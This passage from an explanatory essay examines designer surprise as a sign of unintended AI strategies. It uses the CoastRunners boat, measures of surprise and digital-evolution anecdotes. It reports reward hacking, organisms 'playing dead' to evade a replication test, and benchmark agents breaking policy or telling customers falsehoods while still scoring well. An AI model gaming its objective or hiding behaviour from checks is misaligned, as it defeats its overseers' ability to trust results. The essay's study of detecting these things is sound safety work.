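# Designer surprise as evidence of unintended AI strategies

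## Why a designer's surprise might matter

Designer surprise is the gap between what the designer of an AI system expected it to do and what people see it do. The designer is whoever set the system's objective, training or test and can say what the system was for. People who work on AI safety care about this gap because it can be an early sign of an unintended strategy, which is a way of doing a task that the designer would reject if they understood it, even if it scores well. The sign is unreliable because designers are also surprised by good ideas, and some bad strategies don't surprise anyone.

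### Objectives, policies and strategies

Designers rarely write out the behaviour of a modern AI system action by action. They fix an objective, some quantity that a computer can calculate, and let a training procedure look for behaviour that makes the quantity large. In reinforcement learning, a common form of such training, the objective takes the form of a reward: a number that the learning program, or agent, receives as it acts. The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation, and training adjusts that rule little by little. A trajectory is the full record of one run, with the agent's actions and their results in order. If the rewards along a trajectory are r₁, r₂ and so on up to r_T, the total is

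R = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

and training pushes the policy towards runs in which R is high on average. (Many systems count later rewards for less than earlier ones, which changes nothing important here.)

A strategy is coarser than a policy. "Stay on the inside line and overtake on the bends" describes a strategy, but the policy that carries it out may consist of millions of numbers in a neural network, and nobody can identify the strategy by reading them. Designers care which strategy a policy follows, but the training procedure compares only totals, and nothing in R records how the total came about. If one policy does the job and another collects the same rewards in a way the designer would dislike, the procedure does not favor the first.

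An agent in training must also try actions it has not tried before, because it would never find anything better if it only repeated what had already worked. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) described machine learning as a search for a form of behaviour that will satisfy the teacher "or some other criterion". He supposed that a very large number of behaviours would probably do so, and recommended a random element in the search. A designer who writes down a criterion has usually pictured only one or two of those behaviours, and nothing steers the search towards them.

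### The CoastRunners boat

A boat-racing computer game, CoastRunners, became one of the standard illustrations. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, a short post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, described it in December 2016. OpenAI was then using Universe, its software for measuring and training agents, to train them on games that included CoastRunners. Most people who play it take the point to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but players earn points by hitting targets along the route and get nothing directly for progress around the course.

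The researchers assumed that the score would still reflect the informal goal of finishing the race, so they included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark of how well reinforcement learning systems play racing games.

The agent they trained steered into an isolated lagoon instead of finishing the race. There it turned in a large circle, timing its movement to knock over the same three targets just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. Yet it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, and higher than a boat could by completing the course normally.

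Once someone has seen the lagoon, it is easy to work out why circling wins. A boat that follows the course collects only the targets along it, while a boat in the lagoon collects three targets per circuit for as long as the run lasts, so with enough time the circling boat must score higher. DeepMind (2020), Google's AI laboratory, explained the case as a fault of reward shaping, the practice of rewarding an agent for steps toward a goal because it reaches the goal itself too rarely to learn from. Shaping is safe in one form, called potential-based. Each situation s gets a value Φ(s), and a move from s to s′ earns the difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s), leaving discounting aside. An agent that goes in a circle ends where it started, so the differences cancel and the lap earns nothing. The targets in CoastRunners gave new rewards on every lap, which made circling the best available policy by the only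 standard the training used.

The agent had not malfunctioned, and in a table of benchmark results, a score 20 percent above human players would have looked like the work of a very good racing agent. The problem was visible only to someone who looked at the boat's trajectory. In a talk nine years later, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) recalled that Amodei had found the behaviour and was delighted with it, saying "I love this boat" and then "It explains the safety problem."

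Researchers call this specification gaming: the system meets the stated objective without achieving what the designer wanted. When the objective is a training reward or a test score, they also call it reward hacking. They have since catalogued many examples, and the problem now extends beyond games. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the research group EleutherAI, describes a set of about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit that the group built to study how language models learn to cheat on programming tasks. Clark said that there is no difference between the boat and a language model training on some confusing reward that merely correlates with being helpful. The two cases do seem to share the same structure, but the language model's failure may be harder to notice, since a burning boat going round in circles is hard to miss.

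### From surprise to suspicion

In cases like this one, people infer that because the designer did not expect the behaviour, the designer may not have wanted it.

The reasoning is roughly that when the OpenAI researchers accepted the game score as a measure of racing, they were imagining boats that race. Among such boats, a higher score plausibly goes with better racing. Their confidence in the score therefore covered only the behaviour they had imagined, which did not include circling in a lagoon. Once the boat was doing that, its high score no longer counted as evidence of good racing, because the researchers had taken the link between the two for granted.

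Surprise shows only that a strategy may be unintended. It means the designer did not approve the behaviour in advance, but they might still approve it now. If the agent had instead found a faster line through the course that no human player had thought of, the researchers might have been just as surprised, but pleased. A surprising behaviour that proves acceptable is a false alarm. There can also be misses, which are unintended strategies that surprise nobody or that nobody sees. The boat's strategy would have been a miss if the researchers had read the scores but never watched a run.

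The researchers' surprise gave them reason to suspect that the boat's circling in the lagoon was unintended, and they could easily confirm this by comparing it with the purpose of the race. OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have kept the agent from going around in circles. If so, people who had failed to foresee the behaviour could easily have rejected it on sight. The inference from surprise is most useful in such cases, where a designer could never list the bad strategies beforehand but can recognise one when it appears. A single case can't show how often surprising behaviour is unwanted.

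The other remedies in the post also add human expectations that the score left out. An agent could imitate human players, nearly all of whom head for the finish. Or it could train on many similar games and infer a "common sense" reward from them, since races usually have finish lines. OpenAI acknowledged that this last idea could also fail. An agent trained on games with little penalty for leaving the road might wrongly treat leaving the road as unimportant in a new setting, and the designer would be surprised again.

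### An old dispute about surprising machines

The inference assumes that a machine can do something its maker did not expect. People long argued about whether this was possible in any interesting sense, and discussions usually start with Ada Lovelace's 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. Lovelace warned readers not to exaggerate the engine's powers. She wrote that it could not originate anything and could only do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". In the late 1940s, the physicist Douglas Hartree and Turing disagreed about what the new electronic computers were for. According to Gonçalves in *Lady Lovelace's Objection*, Hartree drew on Lovelace's notes to play down the idea that such machines might rival human intellect.

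Turing answered a reworded version of the objection, that a machine can never "take us by surprise". He said machines surprised him all the time, because he either had not calculated enough to know what to expect or had calculated in a hurry and taken risks. For example, he might assume that the voltage was the same at two points in a circuit. Such assumptions were often wrong, and the result surprised him because he had forgotten them by the time the experiment was over.

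This is a large concession, because it makes surprise depend on the observer as much as on the machine, and sometimes on the observer's carelessness. Turing expected critics to say that such surprises reflect no credit on the machine, and he replied only that finding something surprising takes the same mental act whether the source is a person, a book or a machine. But he did not think carelessness explained every surprise. He argued that philosophers and mathematicians tend to assume, wrongly, that anyone who grasps a fact grasps all its consequences at the same moment. Elsewhere in the paper he mentioned a small program of his on the Manchester computer that returned one sixteen-figure number when given another. He defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict the result for a number not yet tried. He also wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often be largely ignorant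 of what goes on inside it, though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent.

It is doubtful that Turing answered Lovelace, because originating something is different from surprising someone. The University of Birmingham's *What got lost in translation when Alan Turing translated Ada Lovelace* calls his substitution of surprise for origination peculiar. Lovelace had herself accepted that the engine might be set to work on arbitrary formulae and produce numerical results that nobody would otherwise have thought of obtaining, although she expected them to have little practical use. Selmer Bringsjord and co-authors made a similar objection in 2001. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, they held that computers surprise us only in a superficial sense, because we are not clever or careful enough or because the hardware fails, and that in none of these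 cases does the computer originate anything. The encyclopedia replies that people originate something nearly every time they speak, by producing new sentences that suit the occasion, and that it is an open question whether computers can do the same.

For a designer with a boat in a lagoon, surprise in the superficial sense is enough. Like Turing with the voltages, the OpenAI researchers assumed that one thing would go along with another and did not check. Turing's assumption was about a circuit, but the researchers had assumed that their objective matched their goal, so their surprise told them something about the objective.

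The mathematician Norbert Wiener had already connected surprise with danger in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He noted that after 10 to 20 hours of play, checkers programs could beat the person who had programmed them, with tactics that "may be quite unforeseen". He then imagined a learning machine trained on war games to direct a real war. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might win on points by sacrificing the country's survival. Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, disagreed in the same journal that September. He wrote that, barring the odd malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Today in Science History, *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*), and that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own or follow from them.

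The boat's behavior supports both Samuel and Wiener. Everything it did followed from a scoring rule that people had chosen, as Samuel would have insisted, but those people had not worked out what followed from the rule, which was Wiener's worry. Samuel's principle is true of the boat, but that doesn't reassure anyone who has to supervise a system like it.

Relying on surprise as a warning raises some harder questions. What makes a behaviour count as surprising, and to whom? When a designer is surprised, how likely is it that something has gone wrong rather than unexpectedly well? Could a measurement replace the human reaction, which depends on someone watching? And when does surprise fail altogether, or come too late to help? Wiener gave an example of surprise coming too late, in which the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning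 that production should have stopped six months earlier.

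## What counts as surprise and how it is measured

A system can surprise people for reasons that have little to do with the system. They may never have known how it works, or they may have forgotten an assumption, as Turing did with the voltages. Designers who want to treat surprise as evidence need a definition that excludes these cases. If they have thousands of runs to check, they also need a way to measure how surprising each run is.

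### The emergence test

One definition comes from artificial life, a field in which researchers build simulated or robotic creatures to study lifelike behaviour. In the 1990s they often called behaviour "emergent", meaning roughly that many simple parts had together produced something that seemed to go well beyond them. In *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life* (1999), Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère complained that people used the word too freely. They wrote that a programmer whose bank accounting program behaves unexpectedly prepares to debug it, whereas researchers who see a society of simulated agents do something surprising may document the behaviour as emergent and move on without looking for the cause.

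They proposed a test for when a system deserves the label. It involves a designer and an observer, who may be the same person, and it has three clauses:

1. *Design.* The designer builds the system by describing local interactions between its components, in a language L1.
2. *Observation.* The observer knows the design fully, but describes the behaviour of the whole running system over a period of time, in a language L2.
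3. *Surprise.* L1 and L2 are different, and the causal link between the interactions programmed in L1 and the behaviour seen in L2 is not obvious to the observer, who therefore experiences surprise.

A "language" here is a vocabulary for talking about the system. Ronald and colleagues give the example of Langton's ant, a program that moves over a grid of black and white cells. If the ant lands on a white cell, it paints the cell black and turns right. If it lands on a black cell, it paints the cell white and turns left. These rules are all of L1. Over tens of thousands of moves, the ant builds a "highway", a repeating pattern of fixed width that extends indefinitely in one direction. "Highway" is a word of L2, and someone who knows the rules fully is still surprised to see one, so Ronald and colleagues diagnosed emergence.

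The observation clause excludes a lot of uninformative surprise that mostly reflects ignorance of how a system works. An observer who knows the design can still fail to see all its consequences, as Turing argued.

CoastRunners fits the three clauses fairly well. L1 contains the points for hitting targets, the boat's controls and the learning procedure. L2 contains racing, finishing and circling in a lagoon. The OpenAI researchers knew what earned points but still expected the boat to race.

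### Whether the surprise lasts

Because people are easily surprised, Ronald and colleagues considered how quickly surprise fades rather than counting every instance of it. How quickly it fades depends on how hard the observer has to work to connect L1 with L2. They compared this to Turing's test of machine intelligence, in which a judge may at first consider a chatty program intelligent, then change their mind after thinking about the conversation.

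Ronald and colleagues refused to call a robot's wall-following emergent. The robot's designer had given it two behaviours, avoiding obstacles and seeking walls. Another researcher, Steels, had called the wall-following emergent because nothing in the robot sensed or used the idea of keeping a constant distance from a wall. Ronald and colleagues replied that anyone who knew about the two simpler behaviours could readily deduce the result.

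Simulated flocks of birds were a harder case. Each bird follows three rules. It avoids crowding its neighbours, steers towards their average heading, and steers towards their average position. The resulting flock parts smoothly around an obstacle and rejoins. This was a clear case of emergence when it was first reported in 1987, but Ronald and colleagues thought that one could now decline to call it emergent, because the technique had become so common in computer graphics that it no longer surprised people.

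The surprise fades for different reasons in these two cases. An observer of the wall-following robot understands why it follows walls, while someone who has seen a hundred simulated flocks may simply be used to them and have no better idea than before of why three rules produce a flock. The test doesn't distinguish understanding from familiarity, although only understanding is reassuring to someone supervising an AI system.

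The test is also stricter than a designer needs. The boat's circling would arguably fail it because the circling is so easy to explain afterwards, but the researchers' brief surprise was still useful to them. Lasting surprise is a different kind of problem, because the designer cannot explain the system's behavior and so cannot say under what conditions it would stop.

Hindsight makes surprise harder to judge, since a designer who has heard the explanation could easily come to believe they had half expected the behaviour. Ronald and colleagues noted that anyone who thinks of emergence as a departure from the observer's model would want to document their expectations before diagnosing it, so the test would become "Design (Expectations), Observation, Surprise". Documenting expectations first seems a good habit whatever one thinks of emergence. Sipper (2013), in *Commentary on "Genetic Programming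 and Emergence"*, restated the original three clauses unchanged and called the approach epistemological, which is fair because the result depends on what the observer knows.

### Three grades of surprise

Two of the three researchers, Ronald and Sipper, later asked what this meant for engineers with customers. In *Engineering, Emergent Engineering, and Artificial Life* (2000) and *Surprise versus unsurprise* (2001), they distinguished three grades of surprise, modelled on an earlier distinction between the known, the known unknown and the unknown unknown, and illustrated them with invented stories.

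*Unsurprise* is the normal aim of engineering. Suppose a company wins a contract to automate mail delivery in a large office building, using carts that follow lines of fluorescent dye on the floor. The client asks, in L2, for a cart that visits certain areas on each round, doesn't get stuck and leaves people room to walk. The engineer works in L1, laying out the track. The engineer can predict what the cart will do from geometry and past experience with such carts, so there should be no surprises.

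*Unsurprising surprise* stays within well-defined bounds. The same client, pleased with the mail cart, orders a robot to pick up scraps of paper and drink cans from the research department's floors at night. This time the engineer uses an evolutionary method, a search inspired by natural selection, to produce the robot's behaviour. In tests the robot clears 72% of the items it finds, and the client is ready to pay. The engineer is fascinated by the robot's strange trajectories but cannot fully explain them in terms of sensors, motors and control algorithms. If the client wanted a different disposal policy, the engineer could only evolve the robot again. But an engineer who chooses such a method expects to be baffled in this way, which Ronald and Sipper compared to planning your own surprise birthday party.

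*Surprising surprise* leaves the observer "totally and utterly taken aback". In the 2000 paper's example, an engineer builds a neural network to recognise the faces of known troublemakers at the entrance to city hall. It recognises 98.5% of faces in tests but only 2.3% on its first day of operation. The engineer eventually finds that the lighting at city hall caused the failure. This explains the failure in L2, but the engineer still cannot explain it in terms of neurons and the strengths of their connections. The only remedy is to retrain the network on site. Ronald and Sipper wrote that surprising surprise is almost always nasty in engineering. Some researchers in artificial life hope for it, however, because a truly new form of life would have to be astonishing.

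The engineer with the garbage robot is amazed too, so the grades do not simply track how strongly someone feels. They depend on whether the surprise stays within the bounds the engineer had in mind. In both stories, a test result sets the only bound. When the engineers showed off their work, both had a good test result and no explanation for it. One moved into a worse grade only because the lighting changed. A designer may therefore not know in advance which kind of surprise to expect.

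### A trigger for closer testing

Ronald and Sipper distinguished the problems that emergent methods cause for the engineer from those they cause for the customer. The engineer may have to repeat training runs, adjust settings by hand and sometimes give up after spending a lot of money. For example, an evolutionary program that packs goods onto pallets might take a very unpredictable time to find a solution, but anyone can see that the finished packing is fine. For the customer, a program that shares work between web servers may perform well until the servers are saturated and then degrade badly. Their real examples were the handwriting recogniser in Apple's Newton, a handheld computer that the comic strip *Doonesbury* mocked, and anti-lock car brakes, which had sometimes failed dangerously after going on sale.

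Engineers trust conventional methods because they rest on theories that are known to hold within a certain range. Emergent methods have no such range, so Ronald and Sipper thought that only extremely rigorous testing could justify confidence in them. They suggested using the emergence test when a company reviews a product's risks before launch. Conventional engineering would need only minimal testing, but any technology found to be emergent would trigger a stringent review of the testing process before anyone signed off the design. Reviewers would check whether the testing was good enough as well as whether the product had passed, because a product can pass inadequate tests, as the face scanner did when it was tested under the wrong lights.

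The proposal is sensible, but it no longer rules out many systems. Ronald and Sipper gave the emergence label to neural-network classifiers in general, reasoning that an observer who knows every connection still cannot fully explain how the network handles new inputs. By that standard, every large AI model today would trigger the review. Reviewing them all may well be right, but it doesn't help a designer decide which of ten thousand recorded runs to look at. To do that, the designer needs to measure the surprise in individual observations.

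### Shannon surprise and Bayesian surprise

Neuroscientists and psychologists have proposed many measures of surprise. Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022), in *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, compared 18 of them and found that several are interchangeable under common experimental conditions. They also drew on an older distinction between puzzlement (how badly an observation fits what someone expected) and enlightenment (how much it changes their mind).

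The simplest measure of puzzlement is Shannon surprise, also called surprisal, which comes from information theory:

Shannon surprise = −log₂ p(observation)

Here p is the probability the observer gave to the observation beforehand. With base-2 logarithms, surprise is measured in bits. An event with probability 1/2 carries one bit of surprise, an event with probability 1/8 carries three, and a certain event carries none.

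However, improbability alone is a poor guide to what people find surprising. The usual counterexample is a television screen showing white noise, or "snow", which *Novelty or Surprise?* (Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre, 2013) used to separate the two kinds of measure. Each frame has an enormous Shannon surprise because it is one of a vast number of equally likely patterns of dots, but viewers soon get bored. They have come to expect random frames, so another one does not change their beliefs.

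Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention* (2005), therefore defined surprise by its effect on belief. The observer starts with a probability P(M) for each hypothesis M about the world. After an observation D, Bayes' theorem gives the new probability:

P(M | D) = P(D | M) × P(M) / P(D)

Bayesian surprise is the KL divergence between the beliefs after and before, where KL divergence is a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another:

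Bayesian surprise = Σ P(M | D) × log₂ [ P(M | D) / P(M) ]

The sum runs over all the hypotheses. If an observation changes no beliefs, its Bayesian surprise is zero, however rare the observation is. Itti and Baldi called their unit the "wow", which corresponds to doubling the belief in a single hypothesis.

They also tested whether the measure predicted where people look. Eight volunteers watched video clips of street scenes, television broadcasts and video games while a camera tracked their right eye. Of 10,192 rapid eye movements, 72% went to places with above-average surprise. Where all four viewers of a clip looked at the same spot, the figure was 84%. Bayesian surprise predicted their gaze better than any of five rival measures, including motion and local contrast. This is decent evidence that changes in belief attract attention, but the "beliefs" in the calculation concerned things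 like colour and movement in small patches of the picture, which are very different from a designer's beliefs about an agent's strategy.

### A worked example

Suppose a designer has trained an agent to write programs, and an automatic scorer marks them. The designer gives a probability of 0.95 to "works as intended" and 0.05 to "exploits the scorer". The agent then gets full marks on a very hard task in a few seconds. The designer thinks this would happen with probability 0.02 if the agent works as intended and 0.6 if it exploits the scorer. (All of these numbers are invented.)

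The overall probability of the observation is

0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.019 + 0.030 = 0.049

and its Shannon surprise is −log₂ 0.049, or about 4.35 bits. By Bayes' theorem, the designer's belief in exploitation rises from 0.05 to 0.030/0.049, or about 0.61, and belief in "works as intended" falls to about 0.39. The Bayesian surprise is

0.612 × log₂(0.612/0.05) + 0.388 × log₂(0.388/0.95) ≈ 2.21 − 0.50 = 1.71 bits

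Now suppose instead that a network fault interrupts the run, and that this has probability 0.049 whether the agent is honest or exploiting. The Shannon surprise is again 4.35 bits, but the fault doesn't favor either hypothesis, so the designer's beliefs don't change and the Bayesian surprise is zero. An alarm set at four bits of Shannon surprise would go off for both events. Itti and Baldi made the same point about detectors of statistical outliers, arguing that an event that is very improbable under both hypotheses is a false positive because it doesn't help to choose between them.

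The KL divergence is not symmetrical, and authors differ on which direction to use. Itti and Baldi measured the beliefs after the observation relative to the beliefs before it, as above. Modirshanechi and colleagues define Bayesian surprise as the divergence of the beliefs before from the beliefs after, which gives about 1.05 bits in this example instead of 1.71. Both versions are zero when beliefs don't change. In this example, Itti and Baldi's version can never exceed −log₂ 0.05, or about 4.3 bits, even if the designer becomes certain of exploitation. The other version grows without limit as belief in "works as intended" approaches zero. A threshold chosen for one version would therefore be wrong for the other.

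Modirshanechi and colleagues also show that their version of Bayesian surprise equals an average Shannon surprise minus the actual Shannon surprise. The average is of the Shannon surprise that the observation would have if each hypothesis were known to be true, weighted by the designer's initial beliefs. Here the average is about 5.40 bits and the actual Shannon surprise is 4.35 bits, so the Bayesian surprise is 1.05 bits. For the network fault, both hypotheses give 4.35 bits, so the average is also 4.35 bits and the Bayesian surprise is zero.

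### How much confidence matters

A third measure accounts for how firmly the observer held an opinion. Faraji, Preuschoff and Gerstner (2016), in *Balancing New Against Old Information*, pointed out that an unlikely event need not be unexpected. If you park at a shopping centre next to a green BMW X3 with a 5 on its number plate, the event is very unlikely, but you aren't surprised because you had no expectation about which car would be there. If you park at work, where a little red car has stood in the next space every morning, the green BMW may well surprise you.

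In another of their examples, coworkers are waiting to hear which of four candidates will be the new chief executive. One coworker gives candidate 1 a probability of about 0.75 and candidate 2 about 0.25. Another has no idea and gives each of the four 0.25. If candidate 2 gets the job, the Shannon surprise is two bits for both, but Faraji and colleagues hold that the coworker who was committed to candidate 1 should be more surprised.

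Faraji and colleagues' confidence-corrected surprise is the KL divergence of the observer's current beliefs from the beliefs that someone with no prior opinion would form from the observation alone. It can be calculated before the observer updates their beliefs, unlike Bayesian surprise. They thought this more realistic because the brain responds to surprising events within 400 milliseconds, probably before it has learned anything from them.

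The table shows the three measures for the designer in the worked example and for an undecided designer who starts with 0.5 on each hypothesis. Bayesian surprise is the KL divergence of the designer's beliefs after the observation relative to their beliefs before it.

| Initial belief in exploitation | Observation | Belief afterwards | Shannon surprise | Bayesian surprise | Confidence-corrected surprise |
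|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Full marks in seconds | 0.61 | 4.35 bits | 1.71 bits | 4.42 bits |
| 0.05 | Network fault | 0.05 | 4.35 bits | 0 bits | 0.71 bits |
| 0.5 | Full marks in seconds | 0.97 | 1.69 bits | 0.79 bits | 1.50 bits |

The undecided designer ends up far more convinced that the agent is exploiting the scorer, yet is less surprised on every measure. So the amount of surprise should not be read as the probability that something is wrong. That probability also depends on the initial 0.05 or 0.5, which should reflect the base rate, the share of all observed behaviours that are unintended. In the network fault case, confidence-corrected surprise is 0.71 bits even though the observation carries no information about the hypotheses. All of it comes from the designer's prior confidence in the agent. This may accurately describe how people feel, but it makes the measure less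 useful for finding exploits.

### Describing behaviour coarsely

In the worked example, the designer had a simple observation, "full marks in seconds", with a probability attached. A real trajectory is a long list of actions, and every such list is improbable. Suppose a designer can predict each of an agent's actions with probability 0.9, and the agent does exactly what they predicted for 1,000 actions in a row. The probability of that run is 0.9 to the power of 1,000, or about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁶, and its Shannon surprise is about 152 bits. Yet it was the most likely run, and nobody would call it surprising.

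The mathematician Günther Palm measured surprise over descriptions of outcomes instead of the outcomes themselves. In his lottery example, retold by Barto and colleagues, people would be amazed if a state lottery drew 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 but not if it drew 5, 11, 19, 26, 34, 41, although the two draws are equally likely. Palm's explanation is that the first six numbers have a very simple exact description, and only one other draw, the last six numbers, is as simple. Surprise then depends on the probability of getting any outcome with the same description. In a lottery that draws six numbers from 49, each particular draw has a Shannon surprise of about 23.7 bits. The description "the first six or the last six" still has about 22.7 bits, while "no simple pattern" has almost none, because nearly every draw fits it.

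A designer can do the same with trajectories by sorting runs into a few coarse classes, or summarising the actions by their apparent intent, and then asking how probable each class was. The answer depends heavily on the choice of classes. The CoastRunners boat's run in the lagoon was just a very good run when classed by final score, but it was very surprising when classed by whether the boat finished the race.

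Every run has some odd feature, so a designer who watches a run before choosing which feature to judge it by can make any run look surprising. Writing down the classes and their probabilities in advance prevents this, much as Ronald and colleagues suggested for expectations in general. But then the classes can only reflect what the designer thought of beforehand.

### Strategies that nobody listed

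That limitation is worst for strategies nobody thought of, which are the ones a designer would most like to catch. Bayes' theorem redistributes probability among hypotheses that someone has already listed. An unlisted strategy has no probability of its own, and at most has a share of whatever the designer set aside for "something else".

Suppose the agent in the worked example does something that the designer would have given a probability of 0.001 under both "works as intended" and "exploits the scorer". The Shannon surprise is about 10 bits, but the Bayesian surprise is zero because the behaviour doesn't favour either hypothesis. Zero was the right answer for the network fault, but it is wrong here because the designer should conclude that the list of hypotheses is incomplete.

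Adding "something else" to the list is of limited help. Suppose the designer gives it a probability of 0.01, taken from "works as intended". To apply Bayes' theorem, the designer must also say how probable the odd behaviour would be if "something else" were true. If the answer is 0.5, belief in "something else" jumps to about 0.83. If it is 0.01, belief rises only to about 0.09, and if it is 0.001, belief stays at 0.01. The designer has no basis for choosing between these answers, because "something else" doesn't describe anything that could be used to predict behaviour. The result of the calculation therefore depends mostly on a number the designer made up.

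Barto and colleagues found a related gap in methods that treat low probability as a sign of novelty. These methods assume that a system can represent every possible observation in advance, so they leave out observations that fit none of its existing categories. Describing everything at the lowest level, such as a camera's individual pixels, would avoid this gap but bring back the problem with long action sequences. If a clear picture of a face appeared in the television snow, its Shannon surprise, calculated pixel by pixel, would be the same as that of any other frame, because pure noise makes all patterns equally likely.

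A viewer who saw a face in random noise would stop believing that the noise was random. Maguire, Moser and colleagues base their account of surprise on this reaction in *Seeing Patterns in Randomness* (2018). They argue that a surprising observation undermines the observer's model and implies that something else caused it, so improbability alone is not enough. Someone who sees 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 come up in the lottery starts to wonder whether the draw was fair, even if they had never considered that it might not be.

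This describes the boat case better than Bayesian surprise over a fixed list does. If the researchers had listed "races well" and "races badly", a burning boat with an excellent score would have been very unlikely under both. Software can partly detect this by flagging runs whose coarse description is far less probable under every listed hypothesis than the runs that hypothesis normally produces. A flag is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't give the probability that anything is wrong. Someone then has to watch the run and work out which hypothesis was missing.

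## Surprising behaviour and unintended behaviour

A designer who has worked out what the system was doing in a flagged run still has to decide whether they object to it. Surprise depends on what the designer expected, whereas intent depends on what they wanted, and people often expect things they don't want. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a student who copies someone else's homework to get a good mark. No teacher wants this, but few would be surprised by it.

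### Four combinations

Behaviour can be surprising or not, and the designer can accept it or reject it. All four combinations occur in practice.

| | The designer accepts the strategy | The designer rejects the strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Surprising | A digital organism stopped exactly at the end of a food trail by counting its steps | Simulated creatures got high scores for jumping by turning somersaults |
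| Not surprising | Robots evolved to light up when they found food | Customer service agents reached the right result but broke the company's rules on the way |

Three of these cases come from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of researchers' stories. In digital evolution, a program makes altered copies of candidate designs and usually keeps those that score best on a fitness function, which serves the same purpose as reward in reinforcement learning.

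The food trail's designers rewarded organisms for following the trail and penalised them for stepping off it. The organisms could not sense where the trail ended, so the designers expected even the best one to take one step too many and thought a perfect score was impossible. When an organism scored perfectly, they analysed it and found that it counted its steps. Treating the surprising score as a sign of an unintended strategy would have been a false alarm, at least for designers who cared only about this trail. If they had wanted organisms that could follow trails of any length, they would presumably have rejected a fixed count.

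The robots carried blue lights and earned rewards for finding food and avoiding poison. The experimenters expected some conditions to favour altruism, so nobody had to investigate when robots under those conditions evolved to signal where the food was.

The customer service agents come from *τ-bench*, a test of language models for which Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built simulated shops and airlines for the company Sierra. An agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a database, and the benchmark compares the final database with the expected one. Yao and colleagues pointed out that an agent could get full marks while breaking the rules, for example by processing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) examined how three models reached their results on this benchmark and found that between 27% and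 78% of the reported successes involved some violation, such as breaking company policy or telling the customer something false. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because GPT-5 judged most of the violations, including those in its own runs. The benchmark's designers had foreseen this kind of problem, but the scores still didn't show it.

Surprise also depends on what the observer already knows. A team at the University of Freiburg evolved a player for the Atari game *Q\*bert* that collected points through two bugs. One was already known. The other had apparently gone unnoticed through decades of play, even by the game's original developers, and it raised the record score from around 24,000 to nearly a million. Someone who had heard of the known bug would not have been surprised to see the player use it, but using it still wouldn't be good play.

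Whether a strategy is unintended depends just as much on the designer's purpose. In one experiment, researchers disabled a robot arm's gripper and expected the arm only to push a small box around clumsily. The search found movements that forced the gripper open against the box, so the arm could grasp it. Lehman and colleagues describe this as undermining the experimenters' intent. Another team wanted a six-legged robot that could keep walking after damage. They asked for many different gaits, including one in which no foot touched the ground, which they thought impossible. The search produced a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Both robots got around a handicap, which was what the second team wanted, whereas the first team was studying the handicap.

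### The digital evolution anecdotes

Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on digital evolution mailing lists. They received 90 submissions and selected 32 for what they called a "greatest hits" collection, which covers the work of more than 50 researchers. The contributors told their own stories and became co-authors. Until then, most such stories had been told only as comic relief in talks and conversations.

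They counted a result as surprising whether the experimenter's expectations came from intuition, experience or theory, and they asked readers to allow for hindsight.

The anecdotes fall into four groups. In the first, the fitness function did not capture what the researcher wanted. In the second, the evolved solutions exploited bugs in software or hardware, which Lehman and colleagues call "unintended debugging". In the third, legitimate solutions exceeded expectations, and in the fourth, the results resembled something in nature. The fourth group doesn't fit the table well, because some of the experiments had no target. In 1990 Thomas Ray built Tierra, a world of self-copying programs without a fitness function, and expected to tinker with it, perhaps for years, before anything interesting happened. Parasitism and other complex relationships appeared the first time it ran without crashing.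 The parasites surprised Ray, but they didn't conflict with any goal he had set.

The somersaulting creatures belong to the first group. Peter Krcah wanted to breed simulated creatures that could jump, and at first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but also some tall, motionless towers. He then scored them by how far their lowest block rose from the ground. Some very tall creatures now scored nearly ten times better than before, which surprised him. He learned that they weren't jumping only when he watched them. Each had a heavy head on a long pole, and it toppled over and swung its foot into the air.

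Charles Ofria's case was harder to notice. To study how organisms cope with harmful mutations, he tried to stop them from evolving faster replication. His system measured each mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and deleted any mutant that replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates in the main population stayed level for a while and then started to rise. After a period of confusion, Ofria found that the test always used the same inputs, and that organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. Lehman and colleagues call this "playing dead". Varying the inputs helped only partly, and he eventually solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each organism's line of descent. He was surprised only because he was also measuring the main population, since the experiment would have appeared to be working from the test results alone.

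In two other cases, surprising results made researchers suspect an error, but only one case involved an error. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected the search to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. He could find no bug in the evolutionary program, so he suspected the physics simulator. Enormous forces were overflowing its calculation and coming out as zero, so landings that would have been disastrous looked gentle. In the other case, Babak Hodjat was evolving rules for a multiplexer, a device that forwards one of several input signals, and got solutions that seemed to have too few rules to work. His team suspected an error, but when they tested the solution on every possible case, it passed them all. It needed fewer rules because it relied on the order in which the software evaluated them.

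Feldt and Hodjat had equally good reasons for suspicion, so they could not decide from surprise alone which solution to keep. Hodjat could settle the matter by testing every case, because his problem had a limited number of them. Most designers can't do this and have to judge from a sample.

### A list that excludes mere surprise

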